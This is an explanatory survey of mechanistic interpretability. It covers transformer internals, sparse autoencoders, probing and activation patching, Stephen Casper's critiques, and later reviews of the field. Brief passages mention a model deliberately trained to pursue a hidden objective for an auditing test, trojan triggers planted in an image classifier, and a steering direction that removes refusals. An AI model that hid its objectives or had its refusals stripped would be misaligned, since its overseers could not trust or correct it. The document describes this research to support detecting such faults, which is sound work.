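# Critical surveys of mechanistic interpretability: what has been achieved and what remains unsolved

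## What does mechanistic interpretability try to explain, and in what terms?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by describing its internal computations. A neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Engineers choose a layout and a training procedure, and the procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training data. The engineers can then read every weight and still not know how the network arrives at an answer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares working this out to trying to recover readable source code from a program's machine code.

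Testing a network's outputs does not show how it produced them, because two networks can give the same answers for different reasons. One may have learned a general rule, and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore call work "mechanistic" only if researchers study the network's internals and intervene on them to establish cause and effect. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) apply the term more broadly, to any work that describes the inside of a model.

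### From tokens to a prediction

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. To produce longer text, software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

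The model begins by looking up a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. If H stands for the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens in the prompt, each layer updates them in two steps:

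H' = H + Attn(H)

H'' = H' + MLP(H')

(The formulas leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which matters little for what follows.)

Attn is the attention sublayer, the only part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, mixes information from their vectors in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's vector. In the example, heads can carry information about the tower to the last token, "in", where the model makes its prediction. A model with no attention could use only the current token, so the best it could do, as Elhage and colleagues point out, is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

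MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the size of the residual stream. One common function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The MLP's neurons are the units between the two matrices. There are typically four times as many neurons as entries in the residual stream, and each neuron has one activation per token. More broadly, an activation is any number, or list of numbers, that a network computes internally for a given input.

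After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. It is therefore reasonable to ask what a single component contributed, although the contributions are not independent, because later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input.

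### Neurons, features and circuits

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and of one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron would be easier to interpret if it responded to only one thing, for example with a high activation on the word "blue" and almost none elsewhere, and some neurons come close to this.

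Researchers therefore look for a different unit, the feature, which is a property of the input that the model represents internally. For the token "dog", Rai and colleagues suggest features such as "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space in which every possible activation vector is a point. Moving the vector along that direction strengthens the feature, and projecting the vector onto it measures the feature's strength. This assumption works for many features but not all. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) cites a study in which the representations of the days of the week lay on a circle, which no single direction can capture.

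Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy network that packs five features into two dimensions. If the five directions are equally spaced, 72 degrees apart, and one feature is active with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the correct feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are active, they largely cancel. Both of their readings fall to zero after the subtraction, and the idle feature between them reads 0.31 instead. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time.

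Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since five features cannot each have their own neuron when there are only two, but polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four features, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. The average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron even though no directions overlap. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

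Researchers use features and neurons to describe what a model represents, and circuits to describe how it computes one representation from another. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Take the prompt "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", with the name split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". A head in an early layer writes into each token's vector which token came before it, so the vector at "urs" records that "D" preceded it. At the final "D", a head in a later layer uses this information to give most of its attention weight to tokens preceded by "D". It attends to "urs" and raises the logit of "urs" as the next token. This step needs the earlier head's output, and Elhage and colleagues found heads that perform it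 only in models with at least two attention layers.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are overlapping directions, reading neurons one at a time will not reveal them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector h, it computes

h ≈ W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec

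The encoder uses the matrix W_enc and the offset b_enc to turn h into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature in the dictionary. The function φ, for instance ReLU, sets most of them to zero. Each remaining number is the strength of an active feature. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies the columns of the active features by their strengths, then sums the results and a constant offset, b_dec.

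SAEs are trained to reconstruct h accurately with few active features. Training usually minimizes the squared difference between h and its reconstruction, plus the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ results in fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs in this way on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail.

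Neither aim involves meaning. A person or a language model labels each feature afterwards by summarising what the texts on which it is most active have in common. Neither aim takes into account what the model goes on to do with the activations, so meeting both doesn't show that the dictionary lists the units the model computes with.

A transcoder has the same form and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and learns to reproduce the output:

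MLP(H') ≈ W_dec φ(W_enc H' + b_enc) + b_dec

An SAE describes the activations at one place, while a transcoder stands in for a step of the computation, so researchers can trace which features before the step produce which features after it. Both are replacement models, which researchers study in place of the original. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) conclude that features found in a replacement model deserve trust only to the extent that the replacement is faithful, meaning that its computation matches the original's.

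### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether they contain a given piece of information. To look for parts of speech, for example, researchers record the activations for a few thousand words, label each word as a noun, verb and so on, and train a classifier to predict the label from the activations. If it predicts well on words not used in training, the activations contain information about parts of speech.

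The other basic tools change the activations to see how the model's behavior changes. Steering adds a vector to the activations h, giving h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. In some chat models, adding a particular direction makes the model refuse requests, and removing it makes the model comply. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show that the direction is the model's entire representation of refusal.

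Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the model's behaviour then breaks, this suggests that the component mattered. But the rest of the model may never have received the substitute value during training, and that unfamiliar value, rather than the lost information, could cause the break. The average is usually safer than zero, but Rai and colleagues note that if a component's activations lie on a circle, their average is the centre, where no real activation falls.

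Activation patching avoids much of this by borrowing a value from another run of the same model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a prompt with the key information changed.
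3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researchers overwrite one component's activation with the one they saved from the clean run.

They recommend the logit difference as a score, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that this difference equals the logarithm of the odds the model gives "Paris" over "Rome".

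Suppose that the score on the clean run is 3.0, which means odds of about 20 to 1 for Paris. The corrupted prompt names an invented monument, and the score is 0: even odds. With one attention head's output patched in from the clean run, the score rises to 2.4, or about 11 to 1. The share of the lost score that the patch recovers is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.4 − 0) / (3.0 − 0) = 0.8

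or 80%. The figure belongs to this pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching can find components that distinguish the two people. It will miss any component whose job is to make the answer a country, because that job is the same in both runs.

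Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, copying corrupted activations into the clean run, and the two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion, so all are necessary. Restoring them one at a time in a corrupted run shows that only the neuron is sufficient by itself, so a researcher who ran only this second experiment would report a circuit with one part.

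### Presence, use and explanation

These tools support claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that a piece of information is present in the model, which a successful probe shows. A stronger claim is that the model uses the information to produce its output, and researchers must intervene on the model to show this. The strongest is that this use explains the behaviour.

A model's activations often contain information that the model doesn't use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much its word predictions worsened. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it worsened the predictions. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined only trials on which a model had given the wrong answer. A probe on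 the final layer still recovered the right answer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap feature by feature. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements with the instruction to judge them falsely, and used an existing probe for truth. With an SAE, they ranked features by how closely their directions align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Ablating the shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Ablating equally large sets from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and ablating random sets flipped 1%. Part of this difference is expected, because the shared features were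 selected partly for their measured influence on the output. When the team selected features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the difference shrank, with shared features flipping 12.2% and features from the probe's list alone flipping 8.5%. Even so, most of the features the probe relied on had little effect on the answer.

Models can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. Patching certain activations in the middle layers changed the count, although probes recovered little information about the count from those activations. A probe's failure to find information is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use it.

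Explaining what a component does is harder than showing that a model uses it, because the same effect can fit several explanations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a cautionary example from neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. When experimenters suddenly silence a particular brain region in zebra finches, the birds' song immediately breaks down, but it recovers when they permanently destroy the region. The sudden loss reflected the disruption of downstream regions more than the silenced region's own function. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state which operation a component performs, derive what an intervention should change and leave unchanged, and then work out how the components depend on one another.

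Suppose that ablating the later head in the induction circuit stops the model from predicting "urs". This shows that the model uses the head, but not what the head does. It might copy whatever followed the earlier "D", or only signal that a name is due. The copying account makes riskier predictions. If an invented name replaces "Dursley", the head should make the second piece of that name more likely. If the early head is disabled, the later head should fail to locate the text to copy. An account that passes such tests explains at least part of the behaviour, though perhaps only on prompts of that kind.

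Researchers who write a critical survey of this field collect its published results and check which claims the experiments support. They also judge whether the methods have done what their users hoped, and identify which problems remain unsolved.

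## What did Casper and colleagues object to in 2023?

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made his objections in three works. He co-wrote a survey that covered more than 300 papers and appeared online in 2022 and at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning in 2023. Early in 2023 he published the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, twelve blog posts on interpretability research, especially mechanistic interpretability. He and six colleagues also tested whether interpretability tools help people find faults in a network. In all three works he asks for evidence that the tools help engineers do something useful at least as well as other methods do.

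### The survey

*Toward Transparent AI* (2022) reviews what it calls inner interpretability, meaning any method for understanding a network's internal structures and representations. It treats mechanistic interpretability as one branch of this field. Tilman Räuker, Anson Ho and Casper share first authorship, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT is the fourth author.

Räuker and colleagues sort methods by the part of the network that each explains. For weights, the smallest part, researchers can search for the largest set they can switch off while the network still performs one task, which leaves only the weights the task needs. For single neurons, researchers look for the inputs that activate a neuron, or ablate it and see what the network can no longer do. Methods for subnetworks include the search for circuits. The remaining methods, such as probes, deal with representations, the vectors of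 activations that a whole layer produces. Räuker and colleagues also separate methods that make a network easier to read during training, for example by keeping its connections few, from methods for studying a finished network. They warn that many weights and neurons are "frivolous", meaning that removing them changes almost nothing, so learning what they do may explain nothing about the network's behaviour.

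Casper and colleagues judge that "the status quo in interpretability research is largely unproductive". They particularly blame researchers for mistaking hypotheses for conclusions and for presenting their best cases as if these were typical. Suppose a program generates an image that strongly activates some neuron, and a researcher thinks it looks like a dog. Calling the neuron a dog detector on that basis is the weakest kind of evaluation. A better one is to predict that the neuron will respond more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, and then check. The best is to use the finding, for instance to edit the network in a predictable way or to design an image that fools it.

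Räuker and colleagues therefore recommend benchmarks in which one person hides a flaw in a network and others look for it with interpretability tools. Researchers should test explanations on neurons and tasks chosen at random, or on ones that an adversary has picked to be difficult. They should also look for faults in models that people really use, and generate inputs that make a network fail, because a dataset can only reveal failures that its examples already trigger. Räuker and colleagues want explanations to come with estimates of confidence. They also want machines to propose explanations for people to screen, since experts had spent many hours explaining even very simple subnetworks.

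Casper and colleagues base this verdict on their reading of the literature. They cite examples of each bad habit but do not count how many of the 300 papers have it. They call the goals of mechanistic interpretability "ambitious but potentially very valuable", but note that its few successes by then had depended on small models, simple tasks and meticulous experts.

### The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence

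Casper wrote the sequence alone and did not claim to speak for his co-authors. He held mechanistic interpretability to the same standard as any other way of finding and fixing faults, and warned against giving a method credit for being difficult or interesting. He mainly criticised the circuit studies in the online journal Distill and later work in the same style from Anthropic and others. Chris Olah, who leads that line of work at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda, who now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, both commented on the post that made this criticism. Nanda corrected a mistake in Casper's reading of a paper on induction heads.

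Casper argued that success on toy problems is poor evidence that interpretability methods will find the faults that matter. People use neural networks for tasks that nobody can write an ordinary program to do, so dangerous faults in advanced systems will probably not come from mechanisms simple enough to guess. Yet the best-known circuit studies dealt with tasks whose mechanisms a person can easily guess: detecting curves in images, continuing repeated text, or adding two numbers and taking the remainder.

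His most concrete example was a 2022 study of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Kevin Wang and colleagues had examined how the model completes sentences such as one in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to somebody the model has to name. They concluded that it finds all the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the remaining one, "Mary". Casper tried a passage in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday, the text names Charlie again, and Bob then gives a present to someone. The proposed rule gives "Alice", since the other two names occur twice, but GPT-2 small correctly gives "Charlie". The circuit they described may well explain the sentences that Wang and colleagues tested, but it doesn't explain the other ways the model can identify the recipient.

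This example is stronger than the general argument. A network that performs a hard task may still do parts of it in simple ways, and a fault could lie in one of those parts. Casper accepted that researchers need toy models for exploration, but he objected to toy models taking up most of the field's effort.

The objection to hand-picked examples is statistical. A large network contains so many neurons and possible subnetworks that anyone who looks through enough of them will find some that seem to have a coherent explanation. If researchers publish those without saying how many they looked at, readers cannot tell a discovery from a coincidence. Casper compared the striking images on the cover of a 2017 paper by Olah and colleagues, each generated to excite part of an image network, with arbitrary images of the same kind from a public collection. The arbitrary ones were much harder to describe.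 He also pointed to a 2020 experiment by Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues, who got networks to perform tasks just by deleting the weights that did not help. If deletion alone can create a subnetwork that does a task, then finding one inside a trained model does not show that the model uses it.

One reader replied that when two neurons respond to similar photographs, only generated images reveal which aspect of the photographs each neuron responds to. Casper agreed that generated images were useful alongside real examples, but still wanted them tested on a task. In a test he cited, by Judy Borowski and colleagues, real images helped people predict a neuron's responses better than generated images did. He also praised the studies of curve detection and of addition with remainders, which he thought left little doubt about how those networks worked.

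Casper argued that mechanistic interpretability is hard to scale because somebody has to think of an explanation for what the network computes. Working this out from the weights resembles writing a program from examples of its output, or translating one programming language into another, and both are difficult for computers. Circuit researchers had avoided the difficulty by choosing small problems and thinking of the explanations themselves. People cannot do this for every part of a large model, so Casper concluded that only automated methods could scale, and that they were the only kind of mechanistic work the AI safety community should prioritize.

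A commenter thought full automation was too strict a requirement, and suggested that it would be enough for human labour to grow much more slowly than the network. Going from a million neurons to a billion multiplies the labour by 1,000 if it grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but only by 1.5 if it grows with the logarithm of that number. This reply weakens Casper's conclusion but not his premise, because somebody would still have to find a method that needs so little labour.

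In the fifth post Casper accused AI safety researchers of neglecting earlier work. He argued that research on superposition and polysemantic neurons overlapped with an older literature on "disentanglement", the attempt to make each neuron stand for one concept. He also argued that circuit researchers had paid too little attention to work on compressing networks. This complaint does not show that any particular finding is wrong, but groups that study the same problem under different names repeat each other's work and miss each other's results. For example, Räuker and colleagues cite a proof that no method can disentangle a model's representations without supervision unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data. Sparse autoencoders have to rely on such assumptions, including that few features are active at once, and their success depends on whether those assumptions are true.

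His last objection was that engineers hardly used the results. Casper held that the purpose of interpretability tools is to find problems in AI systems, and other methods had already done so. Researchers outside the circuits tradition had found and ablated neurons responsible for biases, labelled the kinds of input on which a network tends to fail, and recovered deliberately planted faults. He asked readers how impressed they would be if circuits researchers had announced the same results.

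Casper anticipated two answers. One is that researchers first have to find out what happens inside networks. He agreed, but asked them to label exploratory work as such and explain how it could lead to something practical. The other is that only mechanistic work could verify that a model will never do a certain thing. He doubted that such verification was within reach, since networks regularly behave unexpectedly when an input is changed too slightly for a person to notice.

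### Two small networks

Casper also based a contest on his complaint about hand-picked tasks. In February 2023 he released two small networks that he had trained on labels generated by secret rules. Entrants had to recover each rule and explain how the network worked. He and Nanda put up $1,500 in prizes for charity. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first challenge within months. They also solved the second, with a reservation, and spent about 24 working hours on each before they began the final tests.

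One network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. Its rule compared each picture x with one particular picture c, of a "1", by adding up the differences between their pixels:

d(x) = Σ |xᵢ − cᵢ|

Pictures at a small or a large distance got the label 1, and those in between got 0. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, found the rule in another form, as a middle band of the score

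s(x) = Σ xᵢ(cᵢ − ½)

If every pixel of c is 0 or 1, then d(x) = Σcᵢ − 2s(x), so a band of values for d(x) corresponds to a band of values for s(x). Their version agreed with the network's own labels on 96.2% of pictures.

They traced this behaviour to a layer of 200 neurons. By their account, 48 respond to pictures that resemble c, 31 respond to pictures that resemble its negative, and 121 do nothing. The network answers 1 if either active group responds strongly enough. Setting neurons to zero gave a misleading result at first. The 31 neurons rest below zero, so raising them to zero pushed almost every picture into class 1. When the two researchers instead disabled the 31 by setting each to its minimum, performance fell to chance on pictures resembling the negative and barely changed on the rest.

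They then applied a stricter test called causal scrubbing. They replaced activations with those from other inputs wherever the explanation implied that the swap should make no difference. If the explanation is complete, the output stays the same. In this test, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), called this a clear win for the field. His one regret was publishing the picture c as a hint, because somebody had used it to find the rule just by experimenting with the network, without any mechanistic work. The contest therefore shows that the methods could explain the network, but not that anyone needed them to discover the rule.

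The other network was a one-layer transformer that labelled pairs of whole numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112. The labelling rule was deliberately irregular. It added 3 to a score if x² was less than 200√y, subtracted 2 if y² was less than 600√x, and made further adjustments, one of which used the remainder of a division by 8. The label was 0 if the final score was negative and 1 otherwise. The transformer labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly.

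Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no trace of these formulas inside it. Attention did little: with the attention weights frozen at their averages, the network gave the same answer on 92.9% of pairs. What remained was close to a pair of sums,

α = a(x) + b(y) and β = c(x) + d(y)

where a, b, c and d are lookup tables with one learned number for each possible input. The network answers 1 if α and β both exceed their thresholds, and the MLP carries out this final "and". Under causal scrubbing the full transformer was still right on 94% of pairs.

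The two researchers concluded that the network had memorised its training data in compressed form and interpolated between the examples, so nobody could read the original rule from its weights. They did not regard this as a loss for mechanistic interpretability, because they had wanted to know what the network does and had explained most of it. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He agreed that it was no defeat for the field, but thought it undermined one reason for optimism, the idea that networks learn neat programs "under the hood". If networks mostly interpolate between examples, people may learn little about the subject a network was trained on from even an excellent account of it. He also wanted to know why the network's mistakes clustered along the curved boundaries between the two labels, which the solution did not explain.

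This example shows that an account of a network's parts can predict most of its behaviour without being a simple algorithm, though one small network with a contrived rule cannot settle how large models work. The account may not be the only one possible, since another analysis of the same transformer gave a fairly different picture of the process. Casper thought the contrast would make an interesting case study.

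He said both were completely toy problems and that future challenges should not be. A reader defended toy problems because they take few resources, anyone can work on them, and they let researchers isolate one difficulty at a time while a method is still immature.

### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues were already working on the hidden-flaw benchmark that the survey had recommended. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), they planted twelve trojans in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. A trojan is a fault that makes the model give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a particular trigger. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can tell whether an interpretation is right.

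There were twelve triggers, four of each of three types. Patch triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Style triggers changed the look of the whole image, for example to that of jaguar fur. Natural triggers were ordinary objects already in the photograph, such as a fork, which led to the answer "cicada". Natural triggers were the most realistic but the least reliable, working between 31% and 43% of the time. Planting all twelve triggers reduced the network's ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

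Casper and colleagues began by testing 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. They ran the tools on images that already contained a patch trigger, an advantage no real investigator would have. Most of the tools still struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple program that marks edges.

The main experiment tested nine feature synthesis methods, seven from earlier research and two new ones. These methods generate or assemble images that push the network towards a chosen answer, so they need no example of the trigger. The team showed the images to 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one method, and the tenth saw the output of all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly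 more than half the time on average, and Casper later gave the best score as 49%. None worked in general for the style triggers. The group that saw all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Casper and colleagues generated images for the ten inner neurons that most strongly promoted the wrong answer, and these helped people less than images generated for the output neuron. They suggest that the network recognises a trigger by a pattern across many neurons, and that single neurons also respond to many things unrelated to the trigger.

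Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has limits. Twelve trojans and a multiple-choice questionnaire are a narrow test, and planted triggers may be easier to find than natural faults because networks learn them unusually strongly. They also hesitate to call a tool worthless just because it fails the test. The experiment included no circuit analysis, and the most successful earlier method came from research on fooling networks. The results are therefore evidence about interpretability tools for image models in general, and only indirectly about the mechanistic work that Casper criticised in his posts. Scores could still improve. A public competition that ended in March 2024 drew four successful entries, one of which set a new record, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

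### Casper's later judgements of sparse autoencoders

By 2024 much of the field's attention had moved to sparse autoencoders. Anthropic was about to publish a study that applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On 5 May, Casper listed ten things the paper might do and gave each a probability. The full list is on the forecasting site Manifold, in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. After the paper appeared on 21 May, Casper (2024) marked it in *EIS XIII* as follows.

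| What the paper might do | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge by eye whether features make sense | 99% | Yes |
| Change the model's output by adjusting hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| Demonstrate a useful type of task on a hand-picked case | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE better than standard methods can | 20% | No |
| Show that a model run through its SAE loses abilities that the SAE's training data did not cover | 20% | No |
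| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data did cover | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault that the data did not cover | 5% | No |
| Detect unusual inputs with an SAE | 15% | No |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the method | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it did not do, where p is the probability he had assigned to it. The three successes add 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points and the seven failures subtract 1.00, for a total of −0.74. This equals the number of things the paper did, 3, minus the number he expected, 3.74. The score therefore measures how far the paper fell short of Casper's expectations, using a list that he wrote, not Anthropic. His forecasts did well, since the paper did everything he thought more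 likely than not and nothing else on his list.

Casper called the experiments brilliant but objected that they repeated old faults by using hand-picked examples and omitting comparisons with simpler methods. He began to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability work was "safety washing", meaning research that does more to make a company look safe than to make its products safe. He also complained that a government had been told in a policy memo that recent advances had solved the black-box problem.

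Several readers objected that the investment firm a16z was to blame for the memo it wrote, and that Anthropic had been open about how much remained to be done. Olah had told *The New York Times* that many challenges lay ahead, although "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Casper called these points basically fair, but maintained that sweeping statements about interpretable features helped to create the misconception. Another reader argued that it was worth knowing whether the method works on a large model, and that independent researchers could not run that experiment. This is a good defence of the paper as science, but it leaves open Casper's question about usefulness. When someone offered the paper's steering experiments as a practical task, he replied that nobody had compared them with other ways of changing a model's behaviour.

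Manifold asked its users whether at least eight of the ten items would happen anywhere by 26 May 2025, for a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. The question's creator invited anyone to argue that they had, then resolved it as "no".

Later in 2024 Casper was more hopeful. He thought interpretability had just begun to produce useful engineering, and his best example was a study in which Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players. He made eight new forecasts for the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, all of which required a fair comparison with other methods. He gave a 60% chance that the researchers would find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data covered, and at most 20% to each of the other forecasts. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that the "next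 paper" was an arbitrary unit, since a team with one good result would publish it at once, and suggested that forecasts should have dates instead. Casper conceded that a paper that did one of the eight things really well would satisfy him. He also wondered whether he should have worried less about the tools failing and more about companies using them to make AI more capable.

In March 2025 he titled another post "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability". That month Anthropic reported a test with a planted flaw, this time in a language model. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The available techniques included SAEs.

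By then, Casper and the researchers he had criticised disagreed less. In January 2025 he co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) with Nanda and several Anthropic researchers. In July Nanda told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, and now saw mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many for making AI safe.

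## How have later surveys judged the field?

Later surveys repeat most of the complaints that Casper and his colleagues made in 2022 and 2023. The surveys differ on how much the field has achieved, largely because they look for different kinds of success.

In their 2024 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves gave the field the very ambitious aim of completely specifying a network's computation, perhaps as explicitly as in pseudocode. They compared the published results to a highlight reel. They also criticised "streetlight interpretability", the study of models under ideal conditions, where they are easier to understand. In their view, how useful someone finds the field for safety depends on which dangers that person expects. Studying a model's internals might reveal that it deceives its developers, but would help less with harm that builds up gradually across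 an economy.

Rai and colleagues wrote a guide for newcomers, arranged by research question instead of technique. They cited doubts from Räuker and colleagues and from Casper about whether the methods scale and are useful. Their list of known circuits supports the doubt about scale. Six of the seven circuits come from toy models, GPT-2 small or a model with 70 million parameters, and the seventh comes from a model with 8 billion. Elsewhere they mention an analysis of how a 70-billion-parameter model answers multiple-choice questions.

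Three larger surveys followed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, came out in January 2025 and was published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later that year. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), came out a year later and was more favourable. Barez and colleagues published the third survey in November 2026.

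### What counts as success

Sharkey and colleagues say that people understand how a network makes decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. A plausible explanation is not enough. Besides the tests that Räuker and colleagues recommended, researchers can replace part of the network with a hand-built version and check that the network still works. The most demanding test is to compare an interpretability tool with other methods on a real task that was not chosen to suit the tool.

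Zhang and colleagues judge the field by whether it produces better models. They criticise earlier reviews for treating it as an observational science, and propose instead to locate the components responsible for a behaviour and change them to make the model safer, more capable or more efficient.

Barez and colleagues ask whether a method helps people with safety tasks, such as detecting deception or identifying a dangerous capability, and whether people could do these tasks equally well without it.

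Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that makes the model refuse harmful requests more often. Zhang and colleagues could count this as a success as long as the model's other abilities did not suffer. Sharkey and colleagues would give it more credit if it worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues would also want to know whether it still worked on unfamiliar requests, and whether a simple instruction in the prompt would have had the same effect.

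### Problems with the methods

Sharkey and colleagues sort the open problems into three groups: the field's methods and foundations, its applications, and its social and institutional setting. They begin with reverse engineering and find serious faults at each of its steps, which are splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions.

Neurons and attention heads are poor units for dividing a network into parts because many are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated roles. Sparse autoencoders were the most popular alternative in early 2025, but researchers had no satisfactory formal definition of the features the autoencoders are supposed to find. These tools also break down the network's activations rather than the weights that its computation depends on.

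Researchers usually describe a part of a network by what its most strongly activating inputs have in common, but this method is unreliable. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which annotators interpreted the same directions very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from. Arbitrarily chosen directions can also have plausible explanations. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found a real unit of computation.

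Sharkey and colleagues criticize the field's testing in language close to that of the 2022 survey: "Conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace". One remedy would be for everyone to study the same few networks, as biologists study fruit flies and mice, so that groups could check one another's results, but the field had not agreed on which networks to use. Another is to compile a simple program into a network's weights and see whether a tool recovers the program. Like Casper, though, Sharkey and colleagues worry that small models may encourage methods that fail in realistic settings.

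Researchers can also work in the other direction, starting with a human concept and using a probe to look for it. This avoids the problem of naming an unknown part, but researchers can only find the concepts they think to look for.

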